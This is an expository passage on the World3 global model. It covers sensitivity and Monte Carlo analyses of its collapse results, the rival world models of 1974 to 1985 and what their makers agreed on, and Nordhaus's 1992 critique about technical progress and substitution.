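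For the same reason, the direction of the change is decisive. If resource use grows as fast as capital, a resource that would last 250 years at constant use is 60% gone after 45 years at the original growth rate. Reaching that point takes 79 years if capital grows by 1.5% a year and 32 years if it grows by 8%. Collapse therefore comes later when capital is less productive, wears out sooner and receives less investment, and earlier with the opposite changes, which most people would call improvements.

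Parameter changes with opposing effects largely cancel. Raising both the capital-output ratio and the lifetime of capital by 10% leaves growth at 4.2%, close to its original rate. This may be why a team that varied parameters by hand found the model so stable.

Vermeulen and De Jongh's changes to these three parameters begin in 1975, so they are better understood as a change in how the economy works from then on. The result is often taken to mean that a small measurement error could have produced the collapse. But if the parameters had been wrong in this way all along, capital in the model would have grown by about 1.5% a year before 1975 as well, and the mismatch with history would have been obvious. The result still weakens the standard run as a forecast, since an economy can easily change by 10% in a few decades.

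### Sensitive parameters as faults and as levers

M. E. Austin and T. R. Cottler carried out another local analysis in 1977. Heath and colleagues count it among the studies of World3, but it may concern World2, because its title refers to the Forrester world model, as does the title of Cottler (1974), *System analysis techniques applied to the Forrester World Model*. Austin and Cottler argued that if small variations in the inputs change a model's output, the output is of "little practical interest". They then discussed which sensitive parameters people could change in the real world to relieve the problems the model showed.

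A parameter that strongly affects the outcome makes a forecast unreliable if nobody knows its value, but it is what a policymaker wants to find if people can control it. People can control the consumption share, for example, but not the amount of ore in the ground.

Hugo Scolnik, a mathematician who helped build a rival world model in Argentina, reported even greater sensitivity in 1979. According to *General Concepts about Global Modeling* (Castro, 2016), he found that changing five parameters by 5% in either direction drastically changed the behaviour mode.

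Castro had used the model's sensitivity in a dispute with Graham Turner, an Australian researcher. In 2012 Turner compared World3 with historical data and asked whether the world was on the cusp of collapse. Castro replied in the same journal that arguments about imminent collapse are premature when they rest on simulation models. He asked whether agreement with the data from 1970 to 2000 had made a collapse in the middle of the century any more likely.

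How much small changes alter the result depends on which parameters are in doubt. Data up to 2000 can rule out the slow version of capital growth, in which the capital stock grows to 1.4 times its 1975 size by 2000, compared with 3.1 times at the original rate. The same data can't test the steep part of the resource table. Castro also pointed out that World3's tables describe departures from conditions in 1970, so they become less reliable as simulated conditions move further from those. Dennis Meadows told Castro in 2012 that he did not trust the model's output once population approached its peak.

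### Changing everything at once

Monte Carlo analysis gives every parameter a probability distribution instead of a single value. The computer draws a value for each parameter, runs the model, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the output is, if the distributions are right.

The method tests combinations of parameter changes, but it can miss rare ones. Suppose a collapse occurs unless ten parameters each fall in the tenth of their range nearest a particular end. If every value in a range is equally likely, the chance of drawing such a combination is one in ten billion, and a million runs would almost certainly contain none.

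An optimisation program can search for combinations of small parameter changes that strongly alter a model's output. It tries a set of values, keeps those that move the output furthest, and searches from there. Danós, Pop and colleagues (2017) applied this approach to World3 in *Towards an OpenModelica-based sensitivity analysis platform including optimization-driven strategies*. They found an unintuitive set of parameters in which small simultaneous changes strongly altered the main stocks.

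Monte Carlo results alone also don't show which parameters cause the spread. A common measure is the share of the output's variance that one parameter explains by itself:

Sᵢ = V(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / V(Y)

Y is the output, Xᵢ is the parameter, E is an average over all the other parameters, and V is the variance. If the three parameters in the capital example vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 10%, the consumption share explains about half of the variance in the growth rate, the capital-output ratio over a third, and the lifetime of capital about a seventh. A second index also includes the effects a parameter has only in combination with others, so a large gap between the two indices shows that the parameter interacts with others.

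Calculating these sensitivity indices takes many runs. Inman, Vimmerstedt and colleagues (2018), in *Application of Variance-Based Sensitivity Analysis to a Large System Dynamics Model*, studied 140 features of possible subsidies in a model of the American biofuel industry. They first screened the features by changing one at a time from 25 different starting points, which took 3,525 runs. They then calculated the indices for the 20 features that seemed most influential and three others added as controls, which took 192,000 runs.

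In *Validity and robustness of system dynamics global models*, Du Plessix (2021) applied both steps to World3. The most influential parameters again included all three that Vermeulen and De Jongh had changed, along with desired family size, life expectancy, the fraction of land harvested, and the delay before pollution appears. A separate analysis of the feedback loops traced the capital sector's instability to the reinforcing loop of industrial investment, and the sector's decline to the lack of resources.

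However, Jochaud Du Plessix, Fenet and Longaretti (2021) argued in *Analysing the validity and robustness of the iconic World 3 global model* that early studies, including the one from 1976, had reached some incorrect conclusions because they assessed the parameters too generically. A uniform change of 10% does have this fault, because it may be far too large for a well-measured parameter and far too small for a guessed one.

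### A million runs

Heath and colleagues tried to match the size of each parameter change to the evidence for that parameter's value. They rewrote World3 in C++ from the 1974 technical report, checked that their version reproduced the standard run, and ran it a million times with different parameter values.

Where the technical report contained enough data, the researchers calculated a parameter's standard deviation from the scatter in the data. Otherwise they assigned one based on the number of sources: 15 to 20% of the parameter's value if it came from intuition or a single source, 10 to 15% for two or three sources, and 5 to 10% for more. They called these percentages essentially arbitrary. They also adjusted for the number of data points, because an average of many points is more certain than an average of a few.

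Heath and colleagues needed a different method for table functions. They estimated a standard deviation at each point of a table from the surrounding data, giving nearby data more weight. For every run, they then drew one random number per table and used it to shift all the points in the same direction. A draw of 0.2, for instance, moves every point down to the value it has a 20% chance of falling below.

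The results varied widely. By 2030, the populations in half of the runs fell within a range of 1.5 billion, and those in 90% fell within 3.76 billion. Some runs passed ten billion, although the standard run peaks at about seven billion. To compare variables, Heath and colleagues divided each variable's standard deviation by its 1970 value in the standard run.

| Variable | Largest standard deviation relative to 1970 value | When |
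|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.43 | About 2070 |
| Industrial output per person | 0.54 | About 2000 |
| Death rate | 0.41 | 2040 |
| Resources remaining | 0.20 | About 2020 |
| Pollution | 3.6 | 2030 to 2060 |

The population figure of 0.43 represents about 1.5 billion people, which is 43% of the 1970 population but only about a fifth of the standard run's peak.

Most runs nevertheless rose and fell much like the standard run. Population usually declined towards 3.5 billion late in the century, and its mean and median stayed below the standard run. Of 100 runs that Heath and colleagues plotted individually, two showed population rising very slowly throughout. They concluded that such futures are possible but improbable without a change of policy, and that more than 95% of runs had nearly the same shape.

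### How firm the 95% is

Heath and colleagues supported the 95% figure by plotting percentiles of all the runs, such as the population that 95% of runs stay below in each year. These lines all have similar shapes, but a percentile line doesn't follow any single run, because different runs can lie on it in different years. A run that held steady at four billion could stay between the lines for a century without affecting their shape. Counting the runs in which population never fell steeply would be a better test. The 100 plotted runs are too few for this, since a count of two in 100 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%.

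Assuming that all parameters vary independently can also make slow growth look either too rare or too common. If the three capital parameters each have a standard deviation of 10% and are independent, capital growth is 1.5% or less in about 5% of draws. If the three always move together, so that all slow growth or all speed it up, the share rises to 16%. But economies with more long-lived buildings may also need more capital per unit of output. If capital lifetime and capital per unit of output rise and fall together, their effects partly cancel and the share drops to about 2%.

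The method for tables barely changes the most important curve, which gives the share of capital needed to obtain resources. With a standard deviation of 20%, a draw of 0.2 lowers that share from 10% to about 8% when half the resource remains, from 20% to 17% at two fifths, and from 50% to 42% at three tenths. The curve still turns steeply upwards at the same place, so no draw can test a world in which the share rises gradually, or starts to rise only when a tenth of the resource is left.

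All million runs also have the same structure, which partly explains why the shape of the results is stable. Heath and colleagues acknowledged that World3 is nearly guaranteed to produce a collapse because it has no renewable resources, and that combining so many things in single variables could cause larger errors than the parameters do.

Whether two runs have the same shape is also a matter of judgement. Tank-Nielsen, writing about system dynamics in general, saw how to judge a model's sensitivity and who should judge it as central questions, and stressed how subjective the answers are. The severity of the decline differed greatly between Heath and colleagues' runs, as the wide spread of death rates around 2040 shows. A modeller might reasonably class a mild decline and a catastrophic one as the same behaviour mode, even though they would affect people very differently.

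### Whether a stable shape answers the 1976 result

Heath and colleagues thought that the model's exact numbers might be of little practical use but that its behaviour was still of interest. This is a reasonable defence against the objection that the collapse results only from a few badly measured parameters. If World3's structure is right and the parameter distributions they assumed are roughly right, most random errors leave the collapse in place.

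It is consistent with Vermeulen and De Jongh's finding that a small deliberate change could prevent the collapse, because a change that is very rare among random draws can still be available to a government. For example, raising the consumption share from 43% to 52.8% of output slows capital growth to 1.5% a year, even if the other two parameters stay the same. If that share had a standard deviation of 5% of its value, a draw this high would occur about three times in a million runs, but a government could try to reach it through taxes and interest rates. Costa-Alves and colleagues extended this approach by having a computer search for the best settings of seven policy levers over 100 years.

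Slower investment is also close to what *The Limits to Growth* recommended. Vermeulen and De Jongh's result therefore weakens the book's forecast but gives some support to its advice. It suggests that much milder restraint than stopping growth might be enough to avoid collapse. Even this restraint would do considerable harm, because output per person would stagnate or fall in a world where most people were poor.

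The effect of a parameter can also depend on the policies assumed in the run. Longer-lasting capital speeds up resource depletion if industry keeps reinvesting the same share of output. In the stabilised runs of 1972, where the capital stock stayed constant, longer-lasting capital saved resources because industry had less to replace.

Preventing a collapse before 2100 may only postpone it. If the world held its resource use at the 1970 level, 60% of World3's resource stock would be gone by about 2120, when the cost of obtaining resources starts to rise steeply. A run that stops in 2100 would look safe. Because nothing refills the stock, any constant rate of use eventually exhausts it, whatever the other parameters are. American Scientist notes that a smaller initial stock generally makes the collapse come earlier.

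This applies more clearly to industry than to population, which might shrink gradually if industry declined slowly enough. A postponement from the early twenty-first century to 2120 is a significant change, because it would give people about a century to find substitutes for scarce materials. World3's equations do not include such substitutes.

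## Rival world models and what their makers agreed on, 1974 to 1985

Testing World3's structure requires modelling the same world in a different way, not just changing the model's parameters. Six groups did this between 1974 and 1977, and each presented its model to the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), which scientific organisations from East and West had founded near Vienna in 1972. Meadows and colleagues compare the six models with World3 in *Groping in the Dark*.

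The first two rivals differ from World3 mainly in how they treat decisions. The general equation of a system dynamics model can be written with one more term:

ds/dt = f(t, s, θ, u)

As before, s is the list of stocks and θ the list of parameters. The new term u is the list of decisions, such as how much a country invests. In World3, its tables determine most of these decisions. In the Mesarovic-Pestel model, a person at a computer terminal makes them. In the Bariloche model, a mathematical procedure searches for the decisions that best serve a chosen goal.

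### Ten regions and a person at the terminal

After *The Limits to Growth*, leading members of the Club of Rome wanted a model that divided the world into regions, relied more on data and established theory, and gave governments advice they could use. Two engineers, Mihajlo Mesarovic in Cleveland and Eduard Pestel in Hannover, led the project and described it for the public in *Mankind at the Turning Point* (1974).

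The model has ten regions, which the teams grouped by location, culture, politics and level of development. Each region has several levels. The causal levels contain processes that the teams thought science could describe, such as ageing and crop growth. The decision level contains choices and values, which they thought a model probably should not represent. Users therefore enter a policy, see the calculated results, and can then change the policy.

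Within each region, one part of the economic model calculates total output and another divides the economy in more detail. Regions affect one another only through the first part, by trade, loans and aid. The model counts goods in both physical units and money, so a region can run short of food because there is too little food or because the region cannot pay for imports. *Multilevel Computer Model of World Development System* (Mesarovic and Pestel, 1974) lists separate submodels for population, food, energy, the economy, water and the environment. The teams wrote each submodel in the style of its discipline, but left the environmental one out of the finished model.

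One set of runs compares the effects of different oil prices. If oil stays very cheap, rich regions depend on it until it suddenly runs out, and their economies decline catastrophically. At a higher price, which the teams calculated to be the best, these regions adapt gradually, and both they and the oil producers end up better off. Still higher prices leave everyone worse off. World3 could not have produced this result because it has no prices. The result supports the economists' view that prices can signal scarcity in time, but only if they rise early enough.

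Another pair of runs compares a population policy in South Asia that begins in 1990 with one that begins in 1995. The delay hardly changes the total population, but up to 150 million more children die. World3 could not show this because it treated the world as a single region.

Because the model leaves decisions to the user, it cannot show where present policies lead until somebody specifies those policies, and two users can get opposite results from it. Most of the general conclusions in *Mankind at the Turning Point*, such as the need for a new global ethic, came from the authors' thinking and not directly from the runs.

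### A model that optimises for basic needs

The Bariloche model began with a 1970 meeting in Rio de Janeiro, where a mostly hostile Latin American audience heard the World3 team's early results. The critics said two thirds of humanity were already in crisis, facing hunger, disease and bad housing. They thought stopping growth soon would make existing inequality permanent. A team led by Amílcar Herrera at the Fundación Bariloche in Argentina then described the society it wanted, which was egalitarian, let everyone take part in decisions, and produced to meet needs instead of to accumulate wealth. The team built the model to test whether such a society was materially possible.

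Before building the model, the team concluded that resources and pollution were not a serious obstacle and left both out. Herrera argued that, with few exceptions, using a mineral does not destroy it, since its atoms remain on the planet. But the argument fails for fuels, and for metals it doesn't address the limit in World3, which is that metal takes more capital to obtain from poorer ore. Copper scattered across rubbish dumps still exists, but collecting it may cost more than the copper is worth.

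The model has four regions: the developed countries, Latin America, Africa and Asia. Each has five sectors, which produce food, housing, education, other consumer goods and services, and capital goods. Output in each sector follows a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula in economics. In its usual form it is:

Q = A × K^α × L^(1 − α)

Q is output, K is capital, L is labour, A is productivity, and α is a number between 0 and 1. If α is 0.4, doubling both capital and labour doubles output, while doubling capital alone raises it by 32%. A region with little capital can therefore use more labour instead, which World3's fixed capital-output ratio does not allow.

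For each year, the computer divides capital and labour among the sectors so that life expectancy at birth, E, is as high as possible:

maximise E(food, housing, education, …)

subject to K₁ + … + K₅ = K and L₁ + … + L₅ = L

Further constraints limit how fast capital and labour can move between sectors. Where those limits do not restrict the choice, the division is best when moving a little capital from housing to farming would add exactly as much life expectancy through better food as it would remove through worse housing.

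The team took the links between needs and life expectancy from statistics on different countries and warned readers not to mistake them for causes, but the optimisation treats them as causes. If people live longer in countries with more schools, the optimisation adds schools to lengthen lives, even if some other factor explains both the schools and the longer lives.

In the published runs, present policies continue until 1980, when the new priorities replace them. Latin America meets its basic needs by the early 1990s and Africa by 2008. Asia does not, because food runs short after 2000 and the population reaches 7.8 billion in 2040, five times its 1960 level.

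The Latin American result depends on total output growing about 23-fold between 1980 and 2060, in a society that the team called "nonconsuming". Output per person rises from $530 to $5,746, in 1960 prices, while the population more than doubles. Growth on that scale could easily run into the limits that the team had left out, although most of it comes after the region has met its basic needs.

The model also assumes that everyone in a region gets an equal share of basic goods from 1980 onward. This makes it useful for testing whether an egalitarian society could feed and house people, but it does not show how a society would make that political change.

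### Four narrower models

**MOIRA** is a Dutch model of world agriculture. The Club of Rome had asked whether the world could meet everyone's needs if its population doubled, and Hans Linnemann's team chose to study food. The model covers 106 countries but only one farm product, edible protein. Farmers decide how much to grow based on prices and costs, governments influence domestic prices, and a world market balances exports and imports each year. In the standard run, food production grows 2.6-fold between 1975 and 2009, yet the number of people without enough food rises from 350 million to 1.16 billion.

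**SARUM** came from the Systems Analysis Research Unit (SARU) of the British environment department. Its head, the physicist Peter Roberts, had been reviewing other people's global models and wanted to learn how hard it was to build one. The first version groups countries by income into three regions, and the later one has fifteen regions. Thirteen economic sectors compete for labour and investment, and prices respond to shortages after a delay. In one experiment, population growth and scarce land make food prices rise rapidly. The team warned against relying on such results and hired the Sussex group, World3's best-known critics, to criticise SARUM too.

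The other two models use input-output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief invented. It starts from a table of how much each industry must buy from the others to make one unit of its own product. Suppose a unit of steel requires 0.3 units of coal, a unit of coal requires 0.1 units of steel, and final buyers want 100 units of steel and 50 of coal:

steel = 0.1 × coal + 100

coal = 0.3 × steel + 50

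The solution is about 108 units of steel and 82 of coal. Applied to dozens of industries, the method shows whether a set of economic targets is consistent. But it describes a single year, so nothing accumulates or runs out unless the modeller adds that separately.

**FUGI** (Future of Global Interdependence), a Japanese model, combines such tables for 15 regions with a model of economic growth. Its makers asked whether poor countries could industrialise without harming exporters such as Japan. United Nations members had set a goal for developing countries to have a quarter of world industry by 2000, which implied about 14% by 1985. FUGI came close to the 1985 figure only when investment shifted from rich countries to poor ones and policy gave priority to industry there.

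**The United Nations model**, which Leontief directed, divides the world into 15 regions with 45 economic sectors each. Its sponsors wanted to know whether the UN's development targets were achievable and how meeting them would affect the environment. In the main scenario, the team fixed growth rates that would roughly halve the income gap between rich and poor countries by 2000, then calculated what that growth would require. Developing countries would have to invest 30 to 40% of their output. The team found no insurmountable physical barrier before 2000 and concluded that the main limits were political, social and institutional.

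The UN model stops in 2000, when industry is still growing in World3's standard run, so it could not have discredited *The Limits to Growth*, although magazine articles reported that it had. The UN team also chose the growth rates itself, so the model could show what growth would require but not whether it would happen.

### Four answers about hunger

Several of the modeling teams examined whether hunger comes from physical limits or from unequal distribution. Their answers follow closely from how each team's model distributes food.

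| Model | Who gets the food | Result |
|---|---|---|
| World3 | One average person | Hunger spreads when world production falls short |
| United Nations | An average person in each region | Production can keep up if yields double or triple |
| Bariloche | Everyone in a region equally | Hunger ends in Latin America and Africa, but not in Asia |
| MOIRA | Twelve groups in each country, by income and by town or country | Hunger grows although food per person rises |

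In MOIRA's standard run, the average person has 46% more food in 2009 than in 1975, yet hunger grows because the poorest people cannot afford the food. World3 could not produce this result. But MOIRA leaves out energy and environmental damage, so it could hardly have shown either of them causing hunger. The project's agronomists separately calculated that the earth could grow 30 times as much food as in the 1970s, but they assumed unlimited fertiliser and labour and no losses to pests.

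Linnemann's team also changed several causes of hunger one at a time. Distribution mattered most in this model. Gradually halving income inequality outside farming reduced hunger by half, while halving population growth reduced it by 30%. Halving economic growth outside farming increased it by 35%.

The policy tests gave less obvious results. When people in rich countries ate less in the model, world prices fell, farmers in poor countries grew less, and hunger did not decline. Freer trade made hunger worse for the same reason. When rich countries spent about 0.5% of their income on buying food for the poor, hunger disappeared, because the purchases raised demand and gave farmers a reason to grow more. These results depend on how strongly farmers respond to prices, but people could check the mechanism against real harvests.

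The Bariloche model's food shortage in Asia, by contrast, can only mean that there is too little food for the population, because everyone there gets an equal share. Together, the models suggest that redistribution could have ended much of the hunger of the 1970s, but that a fast-growing region might still run short of food later.

### What the modellers agreed on

In 1978 IIASA brought the modellers together for its Sixth Symposium on Global Modelling. About twenty specialists had proposed more than 200 questions, which IIASA's staff combined into a questionnaire for all seven groups. Outside critics and other modellers then assessed the replies. From this material, Meadows and colleagues drew up twelve conclusions about the world that they believed every modeller would accept, though the participants did not vote on them.

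The modellers agreed that no known physical or technical obstacle prevents the world from meeting everyone's basic needs, and that these needs go unmet because of social and political arrangements. They also agreed that population and material capital cannot grow forever on a finite planet. The two claims are compatible because people can have enough without endless growth. The modellers also concluded that present policies would widen the gap between rich and poor, that early action achieves more than the same action taken later, and that cooperation often serves countries better than competition. They accepted that nobody had complete information on how much growth the environment could bear.

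Another conclusion was that no purely technical programme tested in any model was enough, and that restructuring social, economic and political systems worked much better. This comparison is biased against technology because none of the models represents the people who would resist a new social order, so reform succeeds whenever the modeller assumes it.

The modellers thought social and political forces were the most important and the worst represented in their models. They usually explained this weakness by a lack of theory and data, but some admitted they had feared that colleagues would laugh at them. None of the seven models includes war. The political scientist Stuart Bremer, who assessed the models' testing, pointed out that there had been about a hundred international wars and a similar number of civil wars in the previous 150 years.

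The modellers also agreed that no one should expect precise predictions from such models. They thought rough knowledge could still be useful, much as a doctor can warn a smoker about heart disease without naming the date of a heart attack.

### Where they disagreed

Some modelers wanted small models that a person could understand, while others thought that only large ones could capture enough of the world to be credible. A model's size affected how much testing was practical. World3 ran quickly, so its makers could try many variations, while MOIRA and Bariloche took much longer to run.

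Estimates of how far ahead a model can usefully project ranged from five to a hundred years. Much of this gap comes from different aims. An economist forecasting next year's exports can say little about 2050, but someone studying population must look decades ahead, because today's children will be parents then. FUGI's runs ended in 1985 and World3's in 2100, so of the two only World3 could show a crisis in the mid-twenty-first century.

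When data on an important link between variables were missing, one group of modellers guessed, as the World3 team had done for pollution damage, and the other left the link out. A guess can make a model seem to rest on more data than it does. Users can judge either choice only if the modellers say what they did.

The groups had no common standard for testing their models. Most thought that reproducing the past was easy and proved little. Bremer disagreed, because few had tried it with data they had not already used to build the model. He doubted that any existing model, with its parameters set using data up to 1940, would reproduce the years to 1975 well. He also suggested, as a rule of thumb, that a model should reproduce three years of the past for every year it predicts. By that standard, a model used to forecast from 1975 to 2100 would have to reproduce history since 1600. The rule is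 unproven and no world model could meet it, but it shows how short the available historical record was relative to the longest forecasts.

### Documentation, testing and use

The modellers agreed that most models were very poorly documented. World3 and SARUM were among the exceptions. Groups that had documented their models well found that it took at least as much work as building them, and few sponsors had budgeted for that.

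Around 1971, the American research institute Resources for the Future built a national model of 185 industries for a US government commission on population growth. Its input-output table had more than 34,000 cells. Interpreting a single run could take more than a day, and the team did no sensitivity analysis. The team never published the equations, and a few years later its members could not have repeated their own runs. In one scenario, the United States used more than one and a half times the world's known reserves of tungsten by 2020. This did not slow anything in the model, because the equations did not connect use with depletion.

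The commission also used the model poorly. In the model's runs, economic growth added more to resource use and pollution than population growth did. The commission left this comparison out of its main conclusions on resources and the environment and wrote there about population growth, which it had been set up to study.

Some of the world models reached people in power. Mesarovic's group demonstrated its model to prime ministers and other officials in 18 countries. The International Labour Organization used an enlarged Bariloche model for a 1976 conference on employment, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development used SARUM for long-term scenarios. But it is hard to find a policy that any of these models clearly changed. At the end of the symposium, IIASA's director said he had heard nobody announce plans for a new model of this kind.

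### How much the agreement proves

Seven groups that reach the same conclusion independently provide much better evidence than one. If they share data and assumptions, they may also share errors. For numerical estimates, statistics gives the size of this effect. Suppose each of n models has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is then:

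σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

If the seven models are independent, ρ is zero and the variance of their average is a seventh of σ². If ρ is 0.5, the variance falls only to 57% of σ², so averaging all seven reduces it less than averaging two independent models would.

Nobody has measured ρ for the world models, but it was probably high. The models relied on a single UN database, and engineers and economists dominated the teams. The groups also knew one another's work. According to Mesarovic and Pestel, members of the Bariloche, SARU and FUGI teams attended the first IIASA conference in 1974, before any of those models was finished. Two of the three people who compiled the twelve conclusions had helped build World3 or the Mesarovic-Pestel model.

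The models' omissions matter even more. Only World3 and the UN model include pollution, and neither Bariloche nor MOIRA includes minerals or energy. A model that omits a limit cannot show that the limit is harmless, so the shared view that no physical obstacle prevents basic needs from being met has much less support than agreement among seven models would suggest. The claim that material growth must eventually stop on a finite planet does not depend on computer models.

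Herrera's group set out to show that a just society could meet everyone's needs. Its model assumed equal sharing and no resource limits, but still could not produce enough food for Asia. This result went against what the group hoped to find, which makes its agreement with other teams more convincing.

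## Technology and substitution: the dispute of 1992 and the model's revision

Twenty years after *The Limits to Growth*, three members of its team, Meadows, Meadows and Randers, updated World3 and ran it again. In *Beyond the Limits* (1992), they concluded that people were already using many resources and releasing many pollutants faster than the earth could sustain. They thought the world could still avoid a decline if it both changed the policies that promote growth and used materials and energy far more efficiently. In *Lethal Model 2*, Nordhaus (1992) replied that the new model was the old one with the same faults, above all that it left out continuing technical progress and substitution for scarce inputs.

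No publication listed the new equations, so Nordhaus worked out seven changes from a computer program that the team sent him. Farmland yielded slightly more but normally lasted 1,000 years instead of 6,000, because erosion had turned out worse than expected. Industry used fewer resources per unit of output and could invest in pollution control. Birth rates and desired family size were lower, and health services lengthened lives more.

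The main run still ended in collapse. By 1990, industry had used only 20% of the world's resources, and the rest would have lasted 110 years at that rate of use. By 2020, use had doubled and the remaining supply would have lasted 30 years. Industrial output per person peaked around 2010 and fell to about 5% of its peak by 2100.

### Nordhaus's production function

To show which assumptions produce this result, Nordhaus left out World3's delays and sectors and wrote a single equation for the world economy:

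Q = A × L^0.6 × R^0.1 × T^0.1 × K^0.2

This is a Cobb-Douglas function, as in the Bariloche model, but output (Q) depends on land (T) and annual resource use (R) as well as labour (L), capital (K) and productivity (A). Each exponent is the percentage by which output rises when its input alone rises by 1%.

Nordhaus kept land constant and let population and labour grow at a rate n. Industry uses a fixed fraction μ of the remaining resource each year, so resource use shrinks at the rate μ but never quite reaches zero. Capital grows as fast as output, as a fixed capital-output ratio implies. If productivity grows at a rate h, then:

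growth of output = h + 0.6n − 0.1μ + 0.2 × growth of output

Solving this and subtracting population growth gives:

growth of output per person = (h − 0.2n − 0.1μ) / 0.8

Nordhaus set population growth (n) at 1% a year and the resource's rate of decline (μ) at 0.5%. Without productivity growth, output per person then falls by 0.31% a year, or 27% in a century, because more people share the same land and a shrinking resource.

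### Four conditions that end growth

The decline can be steeper if an input is essential, meaning that every unit of output needs some minimum amount of it. Nordhaus listed four conditions, each of which is enough to end growth unless technology keeps improving.

| Condition | Long-run result without technical progress |
|---|---|
| Natural resources are essential | Output shrinks as fast as resource use |
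| Land is essential for food | Output stops growing, so output per person falls as fast as population rises |
| Population grows whenever income exceeds subsistence | Income returns to subsistence; if resources are essential too, population dwindles to nothing |
| Pollution is proportional to output and catastrophic above a threshold | Output cannot stay above a fixed maximum |

The maximum in the last row comes from a simple balance. If each unit of output adds ν units of pollution and nature removes a fraction a of the accumulated stock each year, pollution settles at νQ / a. To keep it below a threshold P*, output must satisfy:

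Q ≤ a × P* / ν

Nordhaus used carbon dioxide as an example. He supposed, without claiming it was true, that doubling its concentration, which would add about 600 billion tonnes of carbon to the air, would be catastrophic. If carbon stays in the air for 120 years on average, nature removes 5 billion tonnes a year at that level. About a third of emissions never accumulate in the air, so the world could emit 7.5 billion tonnes a year without passing that level, only a quarter more than it emitted in 1992.

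Nordhaus thought World3 met all four conditions. As in 1973, however, his assumption about population fits World2 but not World3.

The equations also show why adding resources in the 1972 tests could not sustain growth. In Nordhaus's model, doubling the resource raises output by about 9% at every date, but output per person still falls by 0.31% a year, so after 28 years it is back to its initial level. Doubling the pollution threshold doubles the maximum output, but an economy growing at 2% a year reaches the new maximum only 35 years after the old one. A larger stock does not make any input less essential or start technical progress, so it can only postpone the outcome.

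### A quarter of one percent

Nordhaus then allowed productivity to grow. Output per person rises if h is greater than 0.2n + 0.1μ, which with his numbers is:

0.2 × 1% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 0.25% a year

Productivity in developed countries had historically grown by 1 to 2% a year, four to eight times as fast as necessary. When productivity growth at those rates is the only change to its equations, the model produces lasting growth instead of permanent decline. Output per person grows by 0.9 to 2.2% a year and is 2.6 to 9 times as large after a century.

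The result depends heavily on how easily one input can replace another, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. This elasticity is 1 in Nordhaus's equation. An elasticity of 0 means that inputs are needed in fixed proportions. The table shows how much output falls when resource use falls and all other inputs stay the same, assuming resources start out as important as they are in his equation.

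| Resource use compared with the start | Loss of output, elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 9% | 50% |
| 10% | 21% | 47% | 90% |
| 1% | 37% | 91% | 99% |

Elasticities of 1 and 0.5 give nearly the same loss when resource use halves, but very different losses when it falls to a hundredth. Economists could therefore hardly distinguish the two using data from an economy that has never faced severe scarcity. Yet with an elasticity of 0.5, the productivity growth needed to keep incomes from falling eventually rises from 0.25% to n + μ, or 1.5% a year. The higher rate is in the middle of the historical range, while 0.25% is far below it.

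Even with an elasticity of 1, resource use per unit of output must fall greatly. If productivity grows by 1% a year, total output grows by 1.9% while resource use falls by 0.5%, so resource use per unit of output must fall by about 2.4% a year. This amounts to a reduction of 91% in one century and more than 99.9% in three.

Meadows and colleagues gave a different reason to doubt substitution. They argued that one resource can replace another if only a few are running low, but not when many stocks are falling and many pollutants are accumulating at once. This is a good reply to someone who expects aluminium to replace copper indefinitely, but a weaker one to Nordhaus, because in his equation capital, labour and better technology can also replace resources.

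The 0.25% figure also leaves out pollution. If pollution per unit of output is fixed, general productivity growth brings the economy to the threshold sooner. Nordhaus acknowledged that only pollution-reducing technology would help.

Finally, productivity has to keep growing. In the American private economy, output per hour rose by 2.9% a year from 1948 to 1973 but by only 0.9% from 1973 to 1989. Studies of the first years of that slowdown attributed about a sixth of it to depletion and the cost of pollution control. The rest had other causes. This is reassuring about resources, but it also shows that productivity growth can slow for unrelated reasons.

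Nordhaus wrote that critics would go too far if they called the pessimistic scenario impossible, and that only evidence on technology, substitution and population could settle whether growth would continue. He also conceded that the price system, the economists' favourite remedy, has a limit: "A price system can signal absolute scarcity but cannot prevent it."

### What prices and cost estimates show

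If resources were becoming scarcer, their prices should rise relative to wages. Nordhaus found that most had fallen. Between 1880 and 1970, the prices of oil and coal fell by a factor of five to six and a half relative to American wages. The relative prices of copper, iron ore, lead and zinc fell by 1.6 to 2.4% a year over the last century. Even farmland became cheaper, though standing timber did not. For most resources the decline stopped around 1970, but Nordhaus saw no general turn towards scarcity.

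This is good evidence that resources had not yet held back growth much. But a metal whose real price has not changed in a century has also become cheaper relative to wages, because real wages have risen. The economist Robert Stavins, whose comment appeared with the paper, added that prices reflect scarcity only if buyers and sellers are well informed about it.

Stavins agreed with Nordhaus but thought overshoot and collapse might happen with living resources. Some species need a minimum population to find mates and reproduce faster than predators and disease kill them. Below that number they decline even if hunting stops, so hunters were able to wipe out the passenger pigeon without shooting every bird. Stavins thought minerals and fuels were safer because they have owners and market prices, while fisheries and wildlife often have neither. If he was right, World3 represents the safer resources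 in detail but leaves out the most vulnerable ones, since it contains no fish, forests or wildlife.

Nordhaus also estimated how much scarcity would slow growth between 1980 and 2050 by comparing expected output with output in a world where resources stayed as cheap as before.

| Source of the slowdown | Loss of world output in 2050 |
|---|---|
| Energy fuels | 10.3% |
| Other minerals | 2.0% |
| Land | 3.6% |
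| Global warming | 2.0% |
| Local pollution | 3.0% |
| Total | 19.4% |

Spread over 70 years, the total reduces annual growth in output per person by 0.31 percentage points, from 1.6% to about 1.3%. The figure for warming was a compromise between the estimated damage, 0 to 2% of income, and the cost of stopping warming, 1 to 5%. Nordhaus called all the estimates extremely tentative and noted that they omitted tropical deforestation and plagues, among other risks.

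The other discussant, Martin Weitzman, thought Nordhaus's pollution estimate was probably too low. A society can protect its environment by paying for cleaner production or by producing less, but Nordhaus counted only the payments. When extra spending cleans up little, slower growth becomes the better choice. Weitzman calculated that the true cost could be two or three times the spending. Applying that multiple to local pollution raises the total slowdown to 0.35 to 0.40 percentage points a year. As Weitzman said, this does not reverse Nordhaus's conclusion.

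Weitzman thought the wider disagreement arose because ecologists find a limit in every population they study, while economists see a long record of people overcoming limits. But he pointed out that nineteenth-century economists had also expected growth to end. He thought his profession might reverse its view again, and he was less certain of the forecast than Nordhaus was.

### A small model that becomes chaotic

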